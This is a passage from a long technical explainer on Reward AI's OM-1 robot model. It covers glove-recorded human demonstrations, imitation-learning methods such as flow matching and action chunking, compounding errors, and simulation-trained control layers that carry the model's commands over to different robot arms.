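The phrase could also mean the average distance between the recorded path and the true one, which would be more informative. Neither article defines the phrase, gives the hand's speed, or names the baseline, which was presumably visual-inertial tracking alone.

How much a 60% reduction helps depends on the original error. It would cut a 10 mm error to 4 mm, and a 2 mm error to 0.8 mm. An error of 4 mm is about the thickness of a pin on a European plug, so the pin would miss its hole. With an error of 0.8 mm, the pin might land close enough for the robot to find the hole by touch. An average can also hide rare large errors. A mean of 4 mm could come from a constant 4 mm error, or from an error of 1 mm nine times out of ten and 31 mm the tenth time, and a 31 mm error is enough to knock over a glass.

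Published figures for other devices give an idea of the likely range. *HiFi-UMI* collected these from each system's own publication, except for its own result:

| Device | How it tracks the hand or gripper | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| FastUMI | Ready-made visual-inertial tracker | about 10 mm |
| UMI | Camera and motion sensor on the gripper | about 6 mm |
| ActiveUMI | Virtual-reality headset and controllers | about 4 mm |
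| XRZero-G0 | Virtual-reality headset | about 4 mm |
| FastUMI Pro | Base stations in the room plus visual-inertial tracking | about 3 mm |
| HiFi-UMI | Head-worn cameras and motion sensor, with marker cubes on the hands | about 3 mm |

The devices moved differently and each team measured error against its own reference, so *HiFi-UMI* advises treating the numbers only as orders of magnitude. Its 3 mm figure is the mean error against base-station tracking over about 2 m of head movement. On longer recordings, the tracked positions drift by centimetres relative to the room, but the hands' positions relative to each other stay accurate because the same head cameras record both.

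If Reward AI started from an error of 10 mm, the improvement would reduce it to 4 mm, about the same as the headset-based devices, which don't need an electromagnetic source. If it started from 4 mm, the error would fall to 1.6 mm, lower than for any device in the table. The higher starting error is at least as plausible because fast movement usually increases error, and a final error of 4 mm at high speed could still be a good result.

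## How OM-1 learns actions from recordings of people

OM-1 takes in camera images, touch signals, the hand's path and the distance between the fingers. It outputs a direction and speed of movement, a force, and the timing of key events such as a grasp. Darth Sahara and Дорошенко list the same inputs and outputs, and Reward AI says in a caption reproduced by Дорошенко that the model acts at human speed. Neither writer describes the network's type or size, or the recordings Reward AI trained it on. Neither lists a written or spoken instruction as an input, so it is unclear how a user tells OM-1 which task to do.

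The articles make clear that OM-1 learns by imitation. The methods below are the usual ones in published systems, but OM-1 may differ in any detail.

### From a recording to training examples

The sensors in a glove don't all take readings at the same time. A camera might deliver 25 images per second and a touch sensor 100 readings. Software picks a common rate, such as 25 moments per second, and groups the readings closest to each moment. As with tracking, this works only if the clocks agree. If the touch signal arrives 80 ms late, the recording shows the fingers tightening two images before they touch anything, and the policy learns to squeeze without waiting for contact. The data glove in *T-800* (2026) has 18 motion sensors that each take 800 readings per second. A shared broadcast signal keeps them aligned to within one reading, or 1.25 ms.

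Each moment also needs an action. In teleoperation the computer can save the commands the operator sends to the robot, but a human hand receives no such commands, so the software has to work out the action from the hand's path. If the hand is 100 mm from the socket at one moment and 96 mm away at the next, it moved 4 mm in 1/25 of a second, a speed of 100 mm/s. The training example pairs the readings from the first moment with that movement. Half an hour of recording gives 45,000 pairs, although neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

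PsiBot, a robotics company with its own sensor glove, describes a pipeline of this kind in *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery* (2026). Its software converts the person's joint angles into joint angles for the robot and leaves the camera images unchanged. The converted angles describe the hand's current state and are also the actions that the model, Psi-R2, has to predict. Psi-R2 also takes a written instruction, which OM-1 does not, as far as the articles show.

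### Two ways around a mug

The simplest way to train a policy on these pairs is to minimise the squared error:

loss = average of ‖π(o) − a‖²

o stands for the readings at one moment, a for the movement the person made next, and π(o) for the movement the policy predicts. The double bars denote the size of the difference between the two movements. Because this difference is squared, one 4 mm error counts as much as sixteen 1 mm errors.

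This works well when everyone does the same thing in the same situation. But imagine a mug standing between the hand and the socket. Half the demonstrators pass 10 cm to the left of it and half pass 10 cm to the right, and the readings just before they turn are the same. If left is −10 and right is +10, a policy that predicts p has an average loss of

½(p + 10)² + ½(p − 10)² = p² + 100

Passing on the right gives a loss of 200, and going straight ahead gives 100. Training therefore teaches the robot to go straight into the mug, even though nobody took that route. More demonstrations don't help, because their average is still in the middle.

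Jia, An and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MARS Policy* using a simulated navigation task with four possible routes. Policies without randomness tended to settle on one, and sometimes hit an obstacle because they averaged several routes.

### How flow matching chooses a route

Flow matching starts with a random action and moves it, step by step, towards one that a person might have made. During training, the program takes a recorded action a₁, draws a random action a₀, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

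aₛ = (1 − s)a₀ + s a₁

The number s is random and lies between 0 (the random action) and 1 (the recorded one). A network v receives this point, the value of s and the sensor readings, and learns to predict the direction from the random action to the recorded one:

loss = average of ‖v(aₛ, s, o) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

When the robot needs an action, the policy draws a new random a₀ and follows the predicted direction from s = 0 to s = 1. With ten steps, each step adds a tenth of the prediction.

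This loss is also a squared error, so the model still learns an average. Jia and colleagues explain that the random starting point keeps the routes separate. In the mug example, rescaled so that left is −1 and right is +1, the random starts might come from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Halfway through, at s = 0.5, a point at 0.3 could be heading right from a start at −0.4 or left from a start at 1.6. Starts near 0 are more common, so right is about 3.3 times as likely, and the average direction at that point is about +0.47, to the right. As s increases, the route to the right becomes more likely, until the point arrives at +1. Starts below 0 end up on the left in the same way, so the robot passes the mug on one side or the other.

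Diffusion, a closely related method, trains a network to remove noise from an action in many small steps. Like flow matching, it begins with random numbers, so it can also keep several routes. Both methods have to run the network repeatedly for each prediction, typically at least nine times according to Jia and colleagues. Their own policy uses randomness mainly where the demonstrations diverge and otherwise starts from the robot's recent movements. On four tasks with real robots, this cut the computing delay by 83% compared with ordinary flow matching, and the average success rate improved. *MOSS* (2026), which proposes a way to control the choice of route, notes that different behaviours can still blend or disappear in policies of both types.

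It is also unclear how often robots face a choice like the one around the mug. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow matching with squared-error training on 28 common benchmarks, using the same networks for both. The results were similar on most tasks, and flow matching was clearly better only on a few that demanded high precision, such as inserting a part.

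They then had the robot carry out the average of 64 actions from a flow-matching policy, which in the mug example would cause a collision. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, the success rate fell only from 80% to 76%. In pushing a T-shaped block, which researchers often use as an example of a task with several valid routes, it fell from 97% to 95%. The policies evidently hadn't learned separate routes. Pan and colleagues think this is probably because sensor readings are so detailed that two demonstrations rarely show conflicting actions in nearly the same situation.

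They instead attribute the advantage on precise tasks to building the action in several trained steps, with noise added during training. A simple two-step policy that did this, without a random choice at the end, performed about as well as flow matching. So if OM-1 uses flow matching, that could help it insert a plug even if every demonstrator does so the same way. Recordings of many people doing many tasks may contain more real conflicts than these benchmarks, and Pan and colleagues leave that question open.

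### Predicting several actions at once

Most recent policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of a single action. At 25 actions per second, a chunk of 25 covers one second. Predicting a chunk helps the robot stick to a route, because a policy that draws a new random start every 1/25 of a second could choose left, then right, then left again, and still end up at the mug.

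Chunks also help with pauses. People often hold still before they insert something, and Pan and colleagues note that the pauses in the tool-hanging demonstrations varied in length. If a person waits one second before pushing, 24 of the 25 examples from that second have the same view and no movement. A policy that predicts only the next movement may then wait indefinitely, but a one-second chunk that begins anywhere in the pause includes the start of the push.

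The drawback is that the policy doesn't use new sensor readings while the robot carries out a chunk. If a glass starts to slip 0.2 seconds into a one-second chunk, the policy can't respond for another 0.8 seconds. So robots often carry out only the first part of each chunk. Pan and colleagues found that chunk length and the type of network generally affected performance more than the choice between flow matching and squared error.

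Darth Sahara reports that Reward AI uses a separate controller to smooth the transitions between successive predictions. This suggests that OM-1 predicts chunks of actions too, since policies that do so often have trouble joining the chunks smoothly.

### Why force and timing matter

A robot copying a hand's motion through the air needs little more than the hand's path, but during contact the path can be misleading. When a plug sticks at the edge of a socket, a person may push with 30 N while the hand barely moves. A policy that predicts only movement learns from this recording to hold still when it should push. If the policy also predicts force, it can learn to apply the 30 N push.

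Pressing on a surface poses a different problem. Yin and colleagues tested their OSMO glove on wiping because it needs steady pressure, which they describe as hard to infer from images. Suppose a person wipes a board with a sponge that pushes back with 2 N for every millimetre of compression. Compressing it by 3 mm takes 6 N. A robot that copies the person's position will apply no force if the board is 3 mm further away than it estimates, and 12 N if the board is 3 mm nearer. Errors of this size are normal for the tracking devices in the previous section. A robot with a target of 6 N can instead move until it measures that force.

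Letting go depends on timing. If the hand is lowering a glass at 100 mm/s and the fingers open 0.2 seconds early, the glass drops 20 mm. Averaging also causes problems here. If half the demonstrators open their fingers after 1.0 seconds and half after 1.4, a policy that minimises the squared error in finger distance half-opens the hand for the 0.4 seconds in between, and the glass may slide out. A policy that predicts the moment of release would avoid this by opening the hand fully after 1.2 seconds, but that is still too early if the glass hasn't reached the table. A good prediction therefore also has to use the touch signal that shows the glass is resting on the table.

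When a model is trained on several outputs, its developers must decide how much each one counts. If position is in metres and force is in newtons, a 5 mm error adds 0.000025 to a squared-error loss and a 1 N error adds 1, so training would do little to reduce position errors. Developers usually divide each output by its typical spread. If that spread is 10 mm for position and 5 N for force, the same two errors add 0.25 and 0.04.

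Neither article explains whether the force that OM-1 predicts is the grip on the object, the object's push against its surroundings, or both. Experiments with the OmniUMI gripper showed that the two forces can matter in different tasks.

### How small errors grow

The main objection to imitation learning is that a policy's errors lead the robot into situations that weren't in the human demonstrations it trained on. If the gripper drifts 2 mm to the left, the camera image differs slightly from those in the demonstrations. The next prediction may then be slightly worse, which takes the gripper further off course.

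Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on this effect in 2010. In a task of T steps, let ε be the average probability that the policy picks a wrong action in situations from the demonstrations. In the worst case, one wrong action ruins every later step. An error at the first step then costs T steps, an error at the second costs T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives about εT²/2, so the expected number of ruined steps grows with the square of the task's length:

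expected number of ruined steps ≤ εT²

With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 steps for a task of 100 steps and 40 steps for a task of 200. If each error affected only its own step, the bound would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps. Ross and Bagnell showed that quadratic growth does occur in some very simple problems.

One remedy is to let the policy control the robot while an expert supplies the right action for each situation the robot reaches. Ross and colleagues developed this into a method called DAgger. It would be awkward for Reward AI because a person would have to watch and correct the robot, and the main attraction of recording people directly is avoiding work with the robot.

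Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that imitation can do much better without such corrections. Their policy trains with the logarithmic loss, which rewards it for giving a high probability to the recorded actions. Their analysis counts whole attempts instead of single steps. If a policy would match every action of a consistent expert in 98% of the expert's attempts, it also follows the expert exactly in 98% of its own, because both pass through the same situations until they first disagree. It therefore loses at most 2% of the maximum score, however long the task is. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the bound is

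expected loss of score ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) ÷ n

where R is the maximum score, N the number of policies that training can choose from, n the number of demonstrations and δ the probability that the bound fails. If the robot scores 1 for inserting the plug and 0 otherwise, R is 1 and the length of the task has no direct effect. If it scores a point for every good step, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to length instead of its square.

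In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the learned policies worse relative to the expert. But the theory assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly, and its best results also require the policy to use largely the same rule at every step. If the expert's actions vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

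Robot movements cause a more basic problem because the guarantee counts only exact matches. If a person moves 4.00 mm and the policy predicts 4.01 mm, the prediction is excellent but doesn't match. Since this can happen in every attempt, the share of matching attempts falls from 98% to zero and the guarantee becomes useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) make this criticism in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They also prove that for some tasks, any smooth policy without randomness has an error that grows at least in proportion to 1.05ᵀ, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. This happens even though the expert's behaviour is simple and disturbances to the system die out by themselves.

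The reason is that good demonstrations may not show which way to correct an error. A simplified version of their example has the rule

next error = ±1.2 × error + correction

The expert never makes an error, so the recordings don't show whether the sign is plus or minus. A policy that subtracts 1.2 times the error removes it if the sign is plus, but makes it 2.4 times as large at every step if the sign is minus.

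Simchowitz and colleagues built these tasks to be difficult, so their result doesn't mean that every robot policy fails this way. When they compared several methods on one of the tasks, error grew quickly for a policy trained with squared error. Diffusion did better, and diffusion with chunks of four or eight actions did better still. During training, the squared-error policy became more accurate on recordings it hadn't trained on while its performance in the task got worse. A low prediction error on glove recordings would therefore be weak evidence that OM-1 can control a robot.

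In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why chunks help. Errors grow when a policy responds to an error with a bad correction, then to the result with a worse one. The policy doesn't respond to errors during a chunk, so they can fade if the system is stable. If they shrink by 10% per step, a 5 mm error falls to 0.6 mm after 20 steps. A fast controller that keeps pulling the robot's hand towards its commanded position provides this kind of stability, and Reward AI's controller may do so too.

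Such a controller stabilises the hand but not necessarily the object. A glass that has started to tip keeps tipping even if the hand is exactly where it should be. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for unstable systems, the error of any method that learns only from the expert's normal demonstrations grows exponentially in the worst case, so the demonstrations have to change to avoid this.

### What recorded recoveries can repair

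One such change is to add random noise to the expert's actions, so that the recordings show how the expert gets back on course. Zhang and colleagues did this in simulation. On a simulated running robot, it improved the learned policy about as much as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. The noise can have a fixed size, and researchers don't need to know in advance which errors the policy will make.

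People wearing a glove supply some of this variety without trying. For example, when a plug hits the rim of the socket, the person pulls back, turns it slightly and tries again. The recording then contains the image and touch signals from the miss and the movement that corrected it. If the robot misses in a similar way, the policy has an example to follow. The robots in Reward AI's video that tried again after a disturbance may have learned to do so from such recordings.

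But the recording also contains the mistake, so a policy trained to imitate the recording could learn to hit the rim before inserting the plug. Developers can cut the movements that led to the mistake and keep the correction, but a person or a program has to find where to cut. Finding that point is easy in simulation, because the program that adds the noise also records it.

The training data leaves out many serious failures. A recording of a successful attempt can include a small slip that the person corrected, but it won't show how to continue after a glass has fallen off the table. PsiBot trained Psi-R2 only on successful attempts, and *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery* acknowledges that the model therefore can't represent failure. So the company added about 30% more data, all from failed attempts, to train a second model, Psi-W0, which predicts what the camera would show after a given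 action.

A robot also makes errors that people don't. When PsiBot's software converts a person's grasp of an apple into joint angles for a robot hand, the angles are usually slightly off, which can make the grasp fail. The person's own hand fitted the apple, so the recording contains no correction for this error.

A policy can learn the wrong lesson even from a recorded recovery if the sensors missed the reason for it. *KinetIQ Ascend*, from the robot maker Humanoid, describes this problem in teleoperation, where the operator may rely on memories or a view of the scene that the policy lacks. The policy may then learn to respond to something else that happened at the same time. A person wearing the glove might adjust their grip because they felt the plug wobble against a part of the finger that has no sensor. If the cable often swings at that moment, the policy may learn to adjust its grip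 whenever a cable swings. Humanoid uses this to argue for its own training method, reinforcement learning, but the problem can arise whenever a person perceives more than the sensors record.

PsiBot also uses reinforcement learning. Its policy practises with a robot's body inside the predictions of Psi-W0, and PsiBot adjusts the policy until the grasp succeeds. In Reward AI's system, as far as the articles show, only the controller uses reinforcement learning. This training can teach the controller to follow commands accurately on a particular robot, but if OM-1's command is wrong, the controller will still move the plug to the wrong place.

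## How a separate controller carries out the model's commands

A command from OM-1 might be to move left at 200 mm/s and then press with 6 N. A separate program, the control layer trained in simulation, turns this into motor commands for a particular arm. It also smooths the transitions between predictions and compensates for delays and disturbances. Darth Sahara and Дорошенко report that the layer runs at a high frequency however long OM-1 takes to make a prediction. Darth Sahara adds that it allows for the dynamics of the individual robot, which would include the weight of its arm and the friction in its joints. Neither article gives the frequency, the signals the layer receives or any measurement of how well it works.

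Figure has published more about a similar arrangement. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, one network turns camera images and touch signals into target positions for the robot's joints 200 times per second. A smaller network, System 0, follows those targets and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times per second. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 simulations running in parallel, to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. System 0 replaced about 109,500 lines of hand-written code. Figure's video shows the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, but the company gave no error rates or number of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.

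### Commands that arrive late

Suppose OM-1 takes 100 ms to make a prediction while the robot's hand moves at 0.5 m/s. By the time the prediction is ready, the hand has moved 50 mm since the camera took the picture. A controller running at 500 Hz acts 50 times in that interval.

A delay of 100 ms is realistic. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports total delays of 109 ms on a fixed pair of arms and 139 ms on a mobile robot, both using a model from Physical Intelligence. The model took about 97 ms in both cases, and most of the rest was spent sending data over the network and resizing images. The paper also cites OpenVLA, a larger model that still took at least 321 ms after other researchers had optimised it for speed. At 0.5 m/s, the hand would travel 160 mm in that time.

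The model predicts a chunk of future actions, so the robot can allow for its own movement during the delay by skipping the actions whose time has passed. But the prediction can't reflect anything that happened after the camera took the picture. If someone nudges the glass during those 100 ms, the robot reaches for where the glass was, and a fast controller without its own camera images can't correct this.

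The controller can respond to changes in the joint positions, motor currents and force readings, which matter most at the moment of contact. *PAKT* (2026), which presents a method for training robots by guiding them by hand, includes a test in which the robot had to stop once the contact force reached 10 N. A program checked the force only ten times per second, to imitate a slow policy, while the controller ran 1,000 times per second. The force peaked at 33.9 N with one version of the controller and at 22.5 N when an extra program prepared the targets before the controller received them, although both versions followed a path through the air about equally well. The design of the fast control layer therefore affects how hard a robot hits something before the slower policy can react.

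### When two predictions disagree

The simplest way to use action chunks is to carry one out, stop, and wait for the next. If the robot carries out 25 actions at 50 per second and then waits 100 ms, it stands still for a sixth of the time. The pauses also make its movement differ from the demonstrations, in which the person didn't stop every half second. To avoid the pauses, the robot can start computing the next chunk while carrying out the current one, but the two chunks may not join smoothly.

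In the earlier example of a mug in front of a socket, the current chunk might pass the mug on the left and the new one on the right. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that both can be valid ways to continue the same movement, yet switching between them produces a jump. If the old target is 30 mm to the left and the new one 30 mm to the right, the hand has to cover 60 mm before the next action, which requires 3 m/s at 50 actions per second. Averaging the two targets removes the jump but sends the hand into the mug.

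Black and colleagues propose real-time chunking, a method that makes the new chunk agree with the old one. In their tests with real robots, each chunk had 50 actions and covered one second. During the delay before a new chunk arrived, the robot carried out about six more actions from the old one. The algorithm treats those six as fixed and has the model fill in the rest to match, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. The model builds each chunk by flow matching in five steps. At each step, the algorithm estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and pushes it towards agreement.

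Fixing only six actions often isn't enough, because the new chunk can change sides soon afterwards. The algorithm therefore also pulls the next 19 actions towards the old chunk, with a weight of

weight = c × (eᶜ − 1) ÷ (e − 1)

where e is about 2.718 and c falls in equal steps from 0.95 to 0.05. The fixed actions have a weight of 1. The first action after them has a weight of 0.88, and the one 0.3 seconds into the chunk has a weight of only 0.19. The last 25 actions have no counterpart in the old chunk, so the model chooses them freely. This keeps the movement continuous at the switch while leaving the later part of the plan open to what the new images show. The extra calculation raises the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms.

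Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six tasks with two-armed robots, including striking a match to light a candle, plugging in both ends of a network cable and folding laundry, in 480 attempts that took 28 hours of robot time. They measured the share of the task completed per unit of time. Real-time chunking scored highest at every delay, though its advantage over the other methods wasn't statistically significant without added delay. Adding 100 or 200 ms didn't lower its score, while the robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower. At these delays, averaging overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

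The robot also seemed to make fewer mistakes with real-time chunking than with the pausing method. It finished tasks sooner even when the pauses weren't counted, and it did much better at lighting the candle, the only task that didn't allow a second try.

Real-time chunking still leaves some jumps. Hechtl, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Tracking in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used it on industrial arms that had to drop a cube through a hole with a 1 mm margin. When the policy described its path as a smooth curve, the remaining jumps made the robot jerk. The researchers suspect the jerks sometimes helped by wiggling a misaligned cube into the hole.

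Real-time chunking changes the model's prediction, whereas Reward AI's control layer works on predictions that OM-1 has already made. In the mug example, such a layer could spread the 60 mm change over 0.3 seconds, reducing the speed from 3 m/s to 0.2 m/s, but the hand would still cross the space where the mug stands. To prevent that, OM-1 has to produce consistent chunks, and Reward AI may have a method for this that the articles don't mention.

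### A spring and a damper

Engineers can also design the fast layer by hand. A common choice is an impedance controller, which makes the robot's hand behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target. In its simplest form, the rule is

force = stiffness × (target position − actual position) − damping × velocity

With a stiffness of 500 N/m, a position error of 10 mm produces a force of 5 N towards the target. The damping term opposes movement, which keeps the hand from bouncing back and forth around the target. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this rule with a policy that sets a new target 10 times per second, while the controller sends motor commands 500 times per second.

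The spring makes the contact force less sensitive to errors in position. In the earlier whiteboard example, the sponge pushed back with 2 N per millimetre, and a stiff robot that misjudged the board's position by 3 mm pressed with either 0 N or 12 N instead of 6 N. To press with 6 N, a robot with a 500 N/m spring needs a target 15 mm beyond the sponge's surface. The sponge compresses by 3 mm and the spring stretches by the other 12 mm. If the board is 3 mm further away than expected, the force falls to 4.8 N, and if it is 3 mm nearer, the force rises to 7.2 N.

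However, a soft spring lags behind a moving target. If the damping is 100 N for each m/s, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s meets 50 N of resistance. The spring has to stretch 100 mm to overcome it, so the hand trails its target by 100 mm. A spring four times as stiff reduces the lag to 25 mm, but then a 10 mm error during contact produces 20 N of force.

Hechtl and colleagues avoid much of this trade-off by giving the controller a target velocity as well:

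force = stiffness × position error + damping × (target velocity − actual velocity)

Once the hand moves at the target velocity, the damping term is zero and the spring doesn't have to stretch. In their cube task, giving the controller a target velocity reduced the policy's average time from 7.35 to 6.05 seconds. For a person steering the robot at 60 commands per second, it cut the average from 9.31 to 5.34 seconds. OM-1 predicts speed as well as direction, so it could supply that velocity.

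The controller also has to suit the training data. When Hechtl and colleagues trained a policy on recordings made with the velocity term and then ran it without that term, its performance fell sharply. In teleoperation, the operator can get used to the robot's lag and aim a little ahead, so the recorded commands already allow for it. A glove records the path of a person's hand, which includes no such correction. If the robot trails the commands by 20 mm, it performs a different movement from the one demonstrated.

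A fixed stiffness is also a compromise between moving freely and touching things. *ImpedanceMimic* (2026) trained a policy to reproduce both human movements and the forces behind them, and found that these two goals place conflicting demands on the controller. The policy adjusts the stiffness and damping of each joint as it runs, and it reproduced both movements and forces more accurately than matched controllers with fixed values.

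### Training a controller in simulation

*Opt2VLA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published counterpart to Reward AI's design. Its main model predicts where a humanoid's hands and feet should go and how hard it should press. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning in simulation then carry out both kinds of command. They receive the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, some of the joint torques (turning forces), the tilt and movement of its body, its recent actions, and the main model's targets. They output a target angle for each joint 200 times per second. A hand-designed spring-and-damper rule then converts these angles into torques 2,000 times per second.

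The training program scores the simulated robot's behaviour at every step. A simple reward of this kind is

reward = −(position error² + force error² + a × change in command²)

where the number a sets how strongly the reward penalises jerky motion. Consider the whiteboard again, with the position error in millimetres, the force error in newtons and jerkiness left aside. If the board is 3 mm nearer than expected, following the commanded path exactly gives 12 N instead of 6 N and a reward of −36. Stopping 3 mm short gives the right force and a reward of −9. The best result, −7.2, comes from stopping 2.4 mm short and pressing with 7.2 N. The controller thus learns to give way when it meets the board, without anyone programming a rule for that situation. Different weights on the errors would produce a softer or a stiffer response.

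Liu and colleagues' reward also includes reference torques from a program that calculates how the robot could physically produce the required force. Adding these torques reduced the average force error from 17.1 N to 7.0 N in a simulation where the robot pushed a box against a shelf wall with a target force of 20 N.

This kind of training takes a great deal of trial and error, but in simulation a single graphics processor can be enough. 1X, another maker of humanoids, reports in *Redwood Mobility* that a desktop graphics processor can train a two-legged robot to stand and follow walking commands in under an hour. *HERO* (2026) trained a controller for a humanoid's hands on one graphics processor running 4,096 simulations in parallel.

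Making the result work on a physical robot is harder. Developers usually vary the simulation at random, because a controller that does well across many versions is more likely to work on the real robot, whose exact values nobody has measured. When training a policy to follow hand movements, *TopoRetarget* (2026) multiplied the mass of the robot's parts by 0.4 to 1.5 and its friction by 0.7 to 1.3. It also delayed the sensor readings by up to two control steps and pushed on the object at intervals. The choice of what to vary is important, since in *HERO* the robot's hand oscillated rapidly if the training hadn't varied the hand's mass.

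Developers can also measure the real robot and adjust the simulation to match. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) moved each joint of an arm and hand back and forth at various speeds and distances, then adjusted the simulation's stiffness and damping until the simulated joint moved the same way. In *DAPPT* (2026), which taught a robot hand to use tools, the arm drifted because its built-in controller compensated imprecisely for the hand's 1.3 kg weight. The researchers left the controller unchanged and applied random forces of up to 1.4 N to the simulated arm, so that the policy learned to correct the drift.

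They had access to the arm's software, at least in principle. *APEX* (2026) notes that users often can't change the low-level controller on commercial robots, so it adjusts the commands sent to that controller instead. On some industrial arms, Reward AI's layer may likewise have to work through the manufacturer's controller.

### How well learned controllers work on real robots

Liu and colleagues tested their controllers on Digit, a 48 kg humanoid, with 30 trials of each task. When the robot held a box, the average force error was 1.7 N, compared with 0.9 N in simulation. When it pushed a box against a shelf wall, the error was 3.9 N, about the same as the simulated 4.2 N. The error was much larger when it wiped a surface, averaging 7.0 N for targets between 5 N and 20 N. In simulation, the wiping error at the 20 N target was only 1.0 N.

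An error of 7 N is larger than the 6 N force in the whiteboard example. However, the measured force in the wiping test rose very consistently with the target, so much of the error was systematic and calibration might reduce it. Wiping combines pressing with sliding, and real friction may differ from friction in the simulator. Each task also had its own controller, which is a less demanding test than using one controller for everything OM-1 might command.

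Joint sensors can also give the wrong position for the hand. In *Learning Accurate End-Effector Trajectory Tracking with Inertial Feedback for a Quadruped Manipulator*, Kim, Han and Jung (2026) used joint angles to calculate the position of the hand on a four-legged robot with an arm. The result differed from motion capture by 12.6 mm on average. Gears have some play, parts bend and feet slip, and the joint sensors miss much of this. A controller that used only those sensors could detect no error while the hand was more than a centimetre off.

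Kim and colleagues put a motion sensor on the hand and trained a policy to add small corrections to a conventional controller's commands. On the real robot, this reduced the tracking error by 17.3% in one set of test movements and 28.0% in the other. The error was 12.6% and 15.9% lower than with a policy trained without the motion sensor, so the sensor accounts for much of the gain. An arm bolted to a table has no feet that can slip, so it would probably need less correction. The policy worked only after the researchers matched the simulated arm and its sensor readings to the real ones. Without that step, the arm oscillated so badly that they had to stop testing it.

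*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Visual Servo Control with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2026) also adds learned corrections to a conventional controller, for an arm that tracks a target on a conveyor belt. The policy has less to learn because the conventional controller already handles most of the task.

Even a careful simulation can leave out something that matters. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compared a force controller trained on the physical machine with one trained only in a simulation based on a learned model of that machine. The controller trained on the physical machine was more accurate in every test except one, where the two were about equal. A single hydraulic actuator is much simpler to simulate than a robot hand pushing in a plug.

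### Accurate control of a wrong command

If OM-1 aims the plug 5 mm to the left of its hole, a soft spring limits how hard the robot presses the plug against the face of the socket. But if OM-1 also commands a 30 N push, a good force controller will press the misaligned plug against the socket with 30 N.

Liu and colleagues' experiments show how much depends on the model's commands. They tested nine versions of their main model in 90 attempts each, all with the same controllers, so the differences in success came from the commands. An attempt succeeded if the robot completed the task, the commanded force suited an instruction such as "gently" or "firmly", and the average measured force was within 5 N of the command. Success rates ranged from 27.8% to 82.2%. The best version received a history of the robot's joint torques through a dedicated part of the network and also learned to predict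 future torques.

Compensating for disturbances can also be the wrong response. If a person's arm blocks the robot, the robot's joints fall behind their targets much as they would if friction had increased, but pushing harder could hurt the person. Developers therefore often set limits that the learned controller can't override. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* limits the motor torques on its real robot to protect people and hardware, but leaves those limits out of training because they made learning harder. Neither article on OM-1 describes the limits on its control layer.

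## How one model can work on different robots

Reward AI says that one OM-1 model can control robots as different as industrial arms and humanoids. Дорошенко reports that the model doesn't need retraining for each new arm. Darth Sahara writes, a little more cautiously, that the model should carry its learned actions over to other robots because the control layer accounts for each robot's dynamics.

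The reasoning seems to be that OM-1's commands describe only the hand, so the model doesn't need information about the joints, and a new robot needs only a suitable controller. Neither article states this outright, but it is the natural reading because OM-1 learns from the hand's path. The argument works well for the arm but less well for the rest of the embodiment gap.

### One hand position, two elbow angles

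Imagine two simple arms that have only a shoulder and an elbow and move in a flat plane. In the small arm, the upper arm and forearm are each 300 mm long. In the large one, they are 500 mm and 400 mm. Both have to put the hand 500 mm from the shoulder. The angle at the elbow follows from the lengths:

cos(elbow angle) = (upper arm² + forearm² − distance²) ÷ (2 × upper arm × forearm)

The result is 113° for the small arm and 66° for the large one. If a policy learned the large arm's angle and sent it to the small arm, the hand would end up 329 mm from the shoulder instead of 500 mm. A policy that outputs the hand's position can send both arms the same command and leave the controller to calculate the angles, which is called inverse kinematics. The robot in *HiFi-UMI* repeats this calculation 125 times per second for its seven-joint arms.

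The glove may be designed around this idea. The Sina column on OM-1 lists seven degrees of freedom for the Omnibody Hand, far fewer than a human hand has. Three could be for the hand's position, three for its orientation, and one for the distance between the fingers. This is a guess, but it fits the inputs that both news articles list. An arm with a two-finger gripper needs the same seven values.

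### Where the bodies still differ

If the target is 650 mm from the shoulder, the large arm can reach it and the small one can't, whatever the controller does. People extend their reach by leaning or stepping, but the glove records only where the hand went. To deal with this, *HiFi-UMI* replays every recording on a simulated copy of the target robot and discards the ones the robot couldn't carry out, about 2%. But a recording that suits one arm may be impossible for another, so checking against a single arm isn't enough for a model meant for many robots. The number of fingers also limits which grasps a robot can copy.

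**Appearance.** A camera on the glove films gloved fingers, while a camera on the robot films metal jaws. A policy that has learned to judge a grasp partly from how the fingers look may make worse predictions on the robot. Wrist cameras leave most of the arm out of the picture, so replacing an industrial arm with a humanoid's arm changes little. A head camera also shows the arms, often from a different height. Xu, Park and colleagues ran into this problem with HoMMI, which adds a head-mounted view to a handheld recording device. They had to redesign the policy's inputs and outputs and add a controller for the robot's whole body. Their robot then learned to move around and handle objects from human demonstrations, without any teleoperation data.

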